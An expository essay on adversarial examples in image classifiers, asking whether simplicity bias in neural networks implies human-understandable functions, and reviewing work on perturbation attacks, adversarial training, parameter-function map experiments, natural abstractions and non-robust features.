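# Adversarial Examples and Non-Robust Features as Evidence Against the Simplicity of Learned Functions

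## Adversarial examples and the several meanings of simplicity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier, which labels pictures based on their pixel values, labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a different label, often with high confidence.

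Most image classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes the parameters until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Large networks have enough parameters to fit almost any labelling of those examples, even a random one, yet the functions that training finds usually do well on new examples too. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks and their training to arrive at simple functions. Some people also conclude that if what a network learns is simple, people should be able to understand it. Adversarial examples seem to count against that conclusion, because a function whose answer flips on an invisible change to an image seems neither simple nor similar to how a person tells a cat from a dog. How strongly they count against it depends on what "simple" means,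 and researchers use the word in at least five different ways.

### Finding a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and gave it its name. They started from an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l:

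minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimizer to approximate the solution. This method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, they turned randomly chosen photographs into images that the network labelled ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

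Adversarial perturbations can do far more damage than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations made for one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested the perturbations made for one network on the other. The error rate was only 5.9% at the perturbations' original size, but 43% when they were scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused under 3% errors.

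Later work mostly fixes a perturbation budget ε instead, the largest change an attack may make, and measures how often attacks within that budget succeed. The size of the change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets an attack change every pixel, but only slightly. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), so an ℓ2 budget allows a big change to a few pixels or a small change to many. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, common budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on all 3,072 pixel values has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so the two budgets are not equivalent.

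Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. A correctly classified image counts toward robust accuracy only if its margin, the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, exceeds ε. Testing every permitted change is infeasible, so published figures usually give the accuracy under the strongest attack tried, and a better attack can lower them.

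Attacks find their perturbations with the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes how the loss would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

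x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and ∇ₓ L for the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the perturbation changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small perturbations suffice. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, then changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. On this account, networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme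 nonlinearity, so researchers have disagreed about whether fragility comes from complexity or simplicity almost since adversarial examples were discovered.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training trains a network on the worst perturbation of each example instead of, or mixed with, the example itself. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the two half and half, using their one-step attack, and the error of an MNIST network on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as one objective:

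minimize over θ the expected value of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack: for each image, find the change δ within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer part is training: choose the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. With their CIFAR-10 settings (an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and seven attack steps of size 2), one training step goes like this:

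1. Draw a batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. With the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shift every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. Do this seven times.
3. With the perturbed images now fixed and their original labels attached, compute the gradient with respect to the parameters and take one ordinary step that lowers the loss.
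4. Throw the perturbed images away. When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts afresh against the updated network.

The loop in item 2 is projected gradient ascent, though most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, on the negative loss. Each training step requires eight gradient computations instead of the usual one. The extra computation is useful because the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack at large budgets overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Danskin's theorem implies that item 3 lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on seeing the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

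In 2017, their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, while ordinary training of a wide network of the same family gave 95.2% standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same perturbation budget now has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model has 99.5% standard accuracy. Some of this gap is due to differences in architecture. Over all 98 models on that leaderboard track, the average shortfall in standard accuracy drops from 12.0 to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each with an ordinary model of the same or a related architecture.

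### What "simple" can mean

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complained in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that work on simplicity bias left "simplicity" vague. Several precise definitions exist, and they measure different things.

A function can be simple in the sense that it has a short description. The ideal measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the function. No procedure can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it using compression. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. They wrote a network's answers to all 128 possible inputs as a 128-bit string, then estimated how briefly the string could be described using a Lempel-Ziv measure, which belongs to the family of methods behind common file compression.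 The set-up follows *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

Shah and colleagues instead measure simplicity by the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. They count the fewest flat pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible. One piece is enough if a plane separates the two classes, while four are needed if the classes alternate in five slabs.

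A function varies slowly if its output changes gradually as its input changes. By analogy with sound, such a function has low frequency, and one that flips back and forth has high frequency. For functions of bits, sensitivity at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, a measure that *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) applies to language. Images need a rougher proxy. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in the preprint *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, describe a method that blends one picture into another in small steps and adds up how far the model's output moves. They point out that this total cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs, and they propose comparing the model's sensitivity to coarse detail with its sensitivity to fine detail. This comparison fixes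 that problem but changes what simplicity means, because a model that responds only to coarse detail could still do so erratically.

A function depends on few input directions if its output changes only when the input moves along those directions. Shah and colleagues found networks that used one direction out of 50 in artificial data, even though the others would also have worked.

Finally, a network may be simple in having few internal parts. Mingard and colleagues cite pruning studies in which networks kept their performance after losing over 90% of their parameters. This simplicity belongs only to the network's internals, because a network with a dozen working parts and one with thousands can compute exactly the same function.

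Parity is among the simplest functions by description length but the most complex by speed of variation. It takes a string of n inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. It also depends on a single direction, because the sum of the inputs determines the output. But flipping any one input always flips the output, so its sensitivity is n at every string, the highest value possible.

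*Sometimes less is more*, a 2026 preprint on noisy parity, describes parity as a long-standing hard case for gradient-based learning. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a reason why parity is hard for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. On long inputs, the parameter settings that achieve high sensitivity are brittle, meaning that neighbouring settings usually compute much less sensitive functions. Older recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, learn parity easily. A bias towards slow variation can therefore work against a function with a very short description, so evidence for simplicity in one sense does not carry over to another without further argument.

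All five meanings of simplicity differ from using the distinctions that people use. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It has one flat boundary, depends on one direction, and consists of 784 weights and a constant. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under the fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25, although people can easily read the altered digits. The worst perturbation is the pattern of signs of the weights, and people do not readily see anything in that pattern to do with 3s or 7s. Conversely, people tell cats from dogs at a glance, but nobody can write down a short rule for doing it.

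### The inference under test

The hopeful argument about simplicity has three steps:

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. So the functions that trained networks compute are simple.
3. So people can understand those functions.

The move from 1 to 2 depends on the data, because a preference for simple functions can only lead to a simple function if one fits. The move from 2 to 3 is weaker. It infers human understanding from simplicity in one of the five senses above, and the digit classifier shows that a function can be simple in that sense without being understood. "Understand" is also ambiguous here. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a logistic regression and predict its output, but the observer still can't recognize, in human terms, what the weights respond to.

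Four positions divide over these steps.

- The view that trained networks do compute simple functions defends steps 1 and 2, chiefly with simplicity as short description or slow variation.
- Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attack step 3: on their account networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but break under small perturbations and mean nothing to people.
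- Shah and colleagues accept steps 1 and 2, with simplicity as few boundary pieces, and argue that this very simplicity leaves small margins and so causes the fragility.
- The view that fragility comes from many features sharing few neurons attacks step 2 where "simple" means few internal parts, but leaves room for step 3, since the features might make sense to people once someone has separated them.

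## The case that trained networks compute simple functions

A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in a huge number of ways, nearly all of which fail on new inputs. Ard Louis, a theoretical physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues have made the most detailed argument that training usually finds one of the ways that work because those ways are simple. They claim that the mapping from parameters to functions favours functions with short descriptions even before training starts. They tested this on networks small enough that they could list a network's output for every possible input.

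### Random networks on seven yes-or-no inputs

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis ran the first version of the experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had two layers of 40 neurons and the seven yes-or-no inputs described earlier, so each function it can compute is a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The procedure goes like this:

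1. Draw all the network's parameters at random, with no training.
2. Feed in the 128 inputs in a fixed order and write down the 128 outputs.
3. Repeat up to ten billion times and count how often each string turns up. Its share of the draws estimates the function's probability, P(f).
4. Estimate the string's description length, K(f), with the Lempel-Ziv measure, and plot P(f) against it.

If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same string twice. In fact some strings came up again and again, and all the frequent ones had short descriptions. The probabilities respected a ceiling:

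P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. When a is close to 1, each additional bit in the function's description halves the upper bound.

The formula comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that studies description lengths. If we know how parameters map to functions, we can rank the functions by probability and then identify one of probability P using about log₂(1/P) bits. So if the map has a short description, every high-probability function must have one too. This implies that any functions the map favours are simple, but the evidence that it favours some functions over others comes from the experiment.

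Valle-Pérez and colleagues also ranked the functions from most to least common and found that a function's probability was inversely proportional to its rank, following the formula P = 1/(128 · ln 2 · rank), which has no free parameters. Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws. They estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of those, so the rest is extrapolation.

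The result also holds for measures other than Lempel-Ziv compression. Probability correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Functions with short descriptions therefore tend to vary slowly in this system, though parity has a short description and varies rapidly.

### How the preference combines with data

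A learner with a mild bias towards each simple function over each complex one would still learn a complex function almost every time, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of strings with description length K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so half of all strings can be shortened by at most one bit.

In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, showed that ordinary networks prefer simple functions just enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and a hundred million random draws. If each function with a complexity of K bits has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, and there are about 2ᴷ such functions, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The measured distribution was nearly flat. If the preference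 were slightly weaker, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level would together be about a thousand times likelier than those 100 bits simpler.

Since the starting distribution is flat, the data determine which level of complexity wins. Mingard and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S)

S is the training set, and P(f), called the prior, is the probability of f under the random draws. P(S | f) equals 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. If the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit it perfectly, and a learner that picks among them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The prior gives the simple ones far more weight. Averaged over training sets of m examples, a function's weight is roughly proportional to P(f)·(1 − ε)ᵐ, where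 ε is the share of all inputs it gets wrong. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting all 64 examples. If the true rule is simple, the training examples rule out most other simple functions, and the complex ones have almost no weight to begin with.

People train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps on random batches of examples, rather than by drawing parameters at random until the network fits the data. To test whether this matters, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points for each rule and recorded the function each network computed when it first fitted all its training data. The spread of these functions' complexities matched the main trends of the Bayesian prediction. They also cite an earlier comparison that found the two methods agree to a first approximation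 across many datasets and architectures. The argument depends heavily on this agreement, because without it the random draws would be evidence only about untrained networks.

### Weakening the bias

Networks might be biased towards simplicity but generalize well for some unrelated reason. To rule this out, Mingard and colleagues needed to weaken the bias and see whether generalization suffered. Increasing the spread of the initial random weights, σ_w, weakens the bias in networks whose neurons use tanh as their nonlinear function, but hardly affects it in networks that use ReLU, a common alternative. When σ_w is large enough, the tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

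At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, so the distribution over complexity was no longer flat but tilted steeply towards complex functions. Networks that started at σ_w = 1 typically learned functions simpler than the true rule, while those that started at σ_w = 8 typically learned more complex ones and made many more errors on simple rules. In one comparison with 100 training examples, all ten thousand solutions sampled at σ_w = 1 had a Lempel-Ziv complexity below about 70, and all ten thousand sampled at σ_w = 8 were above it.

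Both kinds of network did badly when the true rule was very complex. In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis adds that networks do no better than guessing on average across all possible Boolean functions. He says they succeed in practice because real data are highly structured, and so relatively simple.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on images. They trained plain networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers. On MNIST, replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the rule to learn more complex, reduced the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks. But these networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation. Mingard and colleagues also replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely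 decision boundaries lie around the data. The image results are therefore consistent with the theory but test much less of it.

### Simple patterns first

Two studies of the order in which networks learn support the same view. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. When they nudged the trained parameters in random directions, the high frequencies faded soonest. Few parameter settings produce those frequencies, which is consistent with the results of the random draws. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, for wide, shallow networks, learning time grows as the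 square of the frequency, so a wave with twice the frequency takes four times as long to learn.

This order of learning can protect a network from noise. Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits and added a rapidly oscillating wave to the target values. The network's error against the true labels fell early in training, then rose as the network fit the wave. Slow waves did more damage because the network fit them right away.

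Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier, which separates classes with a single flat boundary, could account for. They measured this with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the true label. The first term is how much the network's prediction reveals about the label, and the second is how much it still reveals once the linear prediction is known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains. On a task that splits the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's success when the network first matched it. A random classifier of equal accuracy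 would have explained only 31%. Later in training the network learned more complicated distinctions but kept the linear one, even after it had fitted every training example.

Both findings describe what networks learn first, and a trained network may have learned much more. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that a network can agree with a linear classifier on most inputs and still have a very complex decision boundary. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found a bias towards low frequencies in networks that classify real photographs. But changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower ones only near the examples of each class. If a simple function is one that varies slowly, the more accurate networks were simpler near the data and more complex elsewhere.

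### From toy networks to large ones

In the published *Peer Review File* for Mingard and colleagues' paper, one referee never accepted the set-up. This referee called a network with seven inputs and 40 neurons per layer extremely unrealistic and suggested a title that limited the claim to that exact network. Mingard and colleagues replied that they had obtained very similar results in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They also compared their model to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of a magnet from which physicists have learned a great deal about real magnets. Another referee liked the small scale for the control it gave.

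The size of the input space is probably a bigger problem than the number of neurons. With seven yes-or-no inputs, the training set covered half of the possible input combinations, while a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 pixel values and is trained on almost none of the possible images.

A simplicity bias at initialization also does not show how complex a large trained model is. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint, describes the bias in untrained networks as a recurring finding across modern architectures. But Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces, beyond the initial simplicity bias. The bias also varies between networks. *Sometimes less is more* reviews work on networks designed to have a bias towards complexity, and on transformers with a simplicity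 bias so extreme that they fail on some noisy data.

Measuring the simplicity of the trained model directly would be more conclusive, but researchers have no agreed way to do it. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), another preprint, argues that a good measure should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained models, and be something that training can optimize. It proposes using the degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's function, but acknowledges that even defining simplicity is hard for an arbitrary function of many inputs. Chang and colleagues' measurements of CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, also use a proxy.

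Even if the theory holds at full scale, it implies only that a trained network is about as simple as its task allows. The flat distribution over complexity puts no upper limit on how complex a function the network will learn when fitting the data requires it. Nobody knows how long the shortest description of a good photograph classifier is, and it could be far too long for anyone to read.

### From short descriptions to human concepts

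A person may not find a short description of something even when one exists. The first million digits of π look random, though a few lines of code generate them all. Anyone who argues that people can understand trained networks because the networks compute simple functions must also explain why the simple way to categorize the world would be the way people do it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in his natural abstraction hypothesis that the world can be summarized in ways that discard most detail but keep what matters for prediction, and that many kinds of minds and machines will converge on the same summaries. For example, an engineer can for most purposes describe a gear by a single number, its angle of rotation, and ignore its trillions of atoms. If such summaries are the simplest way to predict well, then a system biased towards simplicity should find them, and people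 presumably found them for the same reason.

Supporters point out that separately trained networks often develop the same internal features, and that activity in some networks helps predict activity in human brains. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". But many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, and people from different cultures do not always share concepts either.

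Supporters have two replies to adversarial examples. The first is that the networks in question are not good enough yet. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, conjectures that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, and still stronger ones become understandable again as they approach human ability. Adversarial examples would then be a symptom of the middle stage. Results on CIFAR-10 give this reply little support so far. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets almost every unaltered image right, yet researchers still make models robust by training them against attacks. A supporter could fairly answer that sorting small pictures into ten classes is a narrow skill and therefore weak evidence of general ability.

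The second reply is that the data is at fault. In labelled photographs, the easiest boundary between two classes may run along directions that mean nothing to people, and more photographs of the same kind would not change this. Richer data, such as video or three-dimensional scenes, might change it, and so might building human assumptions into training. This reply is more plausible, but it is a partial concession, because if a network needs human-like data or human assumptions to learn human concepts, a preference for simplicity is not enough.

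*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints or goals. Its main illustration is a game in which players turn pixels black or white on a six-by-six grid. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate instruction for every pixel, but if it has to keep its program short, it will form the concept "top half". A second player under the same pressure scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so it will form the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead. The pressure to keep programs short makes each player form concepts, and the player's goal determines which ones.

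A defender replied in a comment on the essay that the hypothesis does not require systems to have similar goals. Lasting disagreement between capable systems with different goals would, the defender said, be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. In the defender's view, each environment has a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions. A system could avoid them by working out everything in full detail, but this might take exponentially more computation or data, so capable general-purpose systems use nearly all of them, while narrower systems use only some. For example, humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

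The reply makes the hypothesis clearer but also harder to test on image classifiers, which are narrow systems trained only to predict a label. If a classifier relies on patterns that people do not use, a defender of the hypothesis can say that these are natural abstractions people have not needed yet. That could be true, and the hypothesis would then survive as a claim about the world, but it would not help anyone who hoped to recognize what today's networks have learned.

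### What the view predicts about adversarial examples

The claim that trained networks compute functions with short descriptions predicts almost nothing about adversarial examples. In the seven-input experiments, the smallest possible change flips one bit, which produces another ordinary input with its own correct answer. For images, Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to a fixed list of training and test images. Two networks that agree on the whole list count as the same function, even if an invisible change to any image on it makes one network mislabel that image and doesn't affect the other.

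The critical sample ratio bears on the question because it rates a network as more complex when its decision boundaries lie close to many of the images, so "simple" on this measure comes close to meaning "hard to fool". But the experiments used the ratio to compare networks, and a network can score much lower than a chaotic one and still have a boundary close enough to nearly every image for an attacker to exploit.

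A function that varies slowly can still be sensitive to tiny changes in its input if it has thousands of inputs, because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained, the effects of many small changes add up. Linear functions are as smooth as non-constant functions can be. But if a linear function of 3,072 pixel values has weights of magnitude 0.01, moving one value across its whole range shifts the output by only 0.01, while an attack that changes every value by up to 8/255 can shift it by about 0.96.

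The view is more helpful in explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their random starting parameters, to classify points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. Both were almost perfect on the curve but differed widely away from it, where they had no data. Yet perturbations made for one network do fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues found even for networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. This should rarely happen if adversarial examples only exploit arbitrary behaviour away from the data. A shared bias towards certain simple functions would help explain why different networks make the same mistakes. It would also mean that those mistakes come from something the networks all learned but people do not see in the same images.

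## The case that networks rely on predictive patterns people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks make the same mistakes because they all learn similar non-robust features, patterns in the data that are predictive but fragile. On their account, these mistakes arise even when training works properly. Training adjusts a network to label images accurately, whether or not people can see the evidence it uses, so a faint pattern that usually accompanies cats is as useful as ears or a tail. Most earlier work had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of input dimensions or by accidents of a finite training set.

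### Defining a non-robust feature

In this work, a feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks or the brightness of one pixel. The definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1, and scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data, and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make.

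- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. In other words, it correlates with the label.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still correlates with the label after the attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way.
- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative.

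These are averages, so a useful feature can still indicate the wrong label on particular images. They also depend on Δ, so a feature that is non-robust under one perturbation budget may be robust under a smaller one.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier's answer as the sign of a weighted sum of features. In the simplest version, the loss falls whenever the sum correlates better with the label, so ordinary training uses every useful feature available, robust or not. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss after an attack, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

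The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than intended, because it includes features whose fragile part predicts nothing. Suppose we add a visible, useful feature to a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The sum correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation, so the sum meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their experiments rule out such combinations, because a network trained on the fragile part alone would do no better than chance on new images.

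### Filtering the training images

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter instead. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and treated the values in its second-to-last layer as its features, since its answer is just a weighted sum of them. They then built a "robustified" training set as follows:

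1. Take a training image x and, separately, another training image chosen at random regardless of its label.
2. Adjust the pixels of the random image, over 1,000 small steps, until the robust network's second-to-last layer gives nearly the same values as it gives for x.
3. Attach the label of x to the result.

The features that the robust network uses should now predict the label about as well as before. Any other feature should keep the value it had in the random image, which has no connection with the label. As a control, the group repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on the filtered images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images:

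| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network in the second row was trained without attacks, yet at the smaller budget it classified almost half the test images correctly under attack. Longer attacks and other types of attack lowered that accuracy by at most two points. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, and changing only the training images can reduce it.

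But the second row is far below the fourth. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a preprint, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found a similar gap. Their network trained on filtered images had 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. To find out why, they checked whether the successful attacks also changed the answers of other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. At 8/255 most did, which suggested that the network had learned non-robust features again. Crawford and colleagues explain that a training set does not determine which features a network will use, partly because robust features can be built from many fragile ones. If they are right, the filter weakens the fragile patterns without removing them, and the experiment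 is only partial evidence for the theory.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The second construction keeps the fragile patterns and makes everything visible useless:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class at random.
3. Perturb the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.

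A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, changes each by about 0.009 on the 0-to-1 scale. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with nonsensical labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects, the same method gave 87.9%. Networks trained on ordinary data got 95.3% and 96.6% right on the two datasets, respectively.

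These numbers are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents of one network or one training sample, because such accidents would not help a second network recognize dogs it has never seen. However, the perturbations might also shift the visible features very slightly towards the target class. Since those features are otherwise unrelated to the random labels, even a slight shift would make them slightly predictive, and the new network might have learned from that. Gabriel Goh called this "robust feature leakage" and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

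A third construction closes most of the loophole. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target by a fixed rule, giving each image the next class in the list, so that every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". Visible features now predict the new labels very well, so a network that learns "pictures that look like dogs are frogs" will do well in training but get almost every real test image wrong. A slight shift of the visible features towards "frog" cannot help much when the whole picture still looks like a dog. To beat chance on the correct labels, the network has to learn the fragile patterns and give them more weight than the visible ones, which point to a different class. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, which is lower than with random labels but stronger evidence that they relied on the fragile patterns.

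The CIFAR-10 figure is easier to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over those classes, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A bias toward "dog" is unlikely to explain the 64.4%, though, since the rule had relabelled all the dogs as something else.

Ilyas and colleagues ran a control that clarifies the difference between the two relabelled sets. They rebuilt both, making the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should use few fragile patterns. A new network trained on the randomly labelled set still scored 25.2% on the true labels, so some visible information probably does leak through. One trained on the set labelled by the fixed rule scored 5.8%, which is below chance, and agreed with the shifted labels on 65.5% of test images. It had learned, for example,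 to label dogs as frogs. With the same rule but perturbations from an ordinary network, the trained network agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of images and with the shifted ones on only 16.2%. It gave some other answer on about 40%, which suggests that the visible and invisible evidence interfered with each other.

The basic result has held up well. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later by other researchers, the networks of Ilyas and colleagues scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after the fixed rule. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% in a replication on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy was well above chance on all five, including 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on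 chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. They did not run the fixed-rule version, so leakage could account for some of this accuracy.

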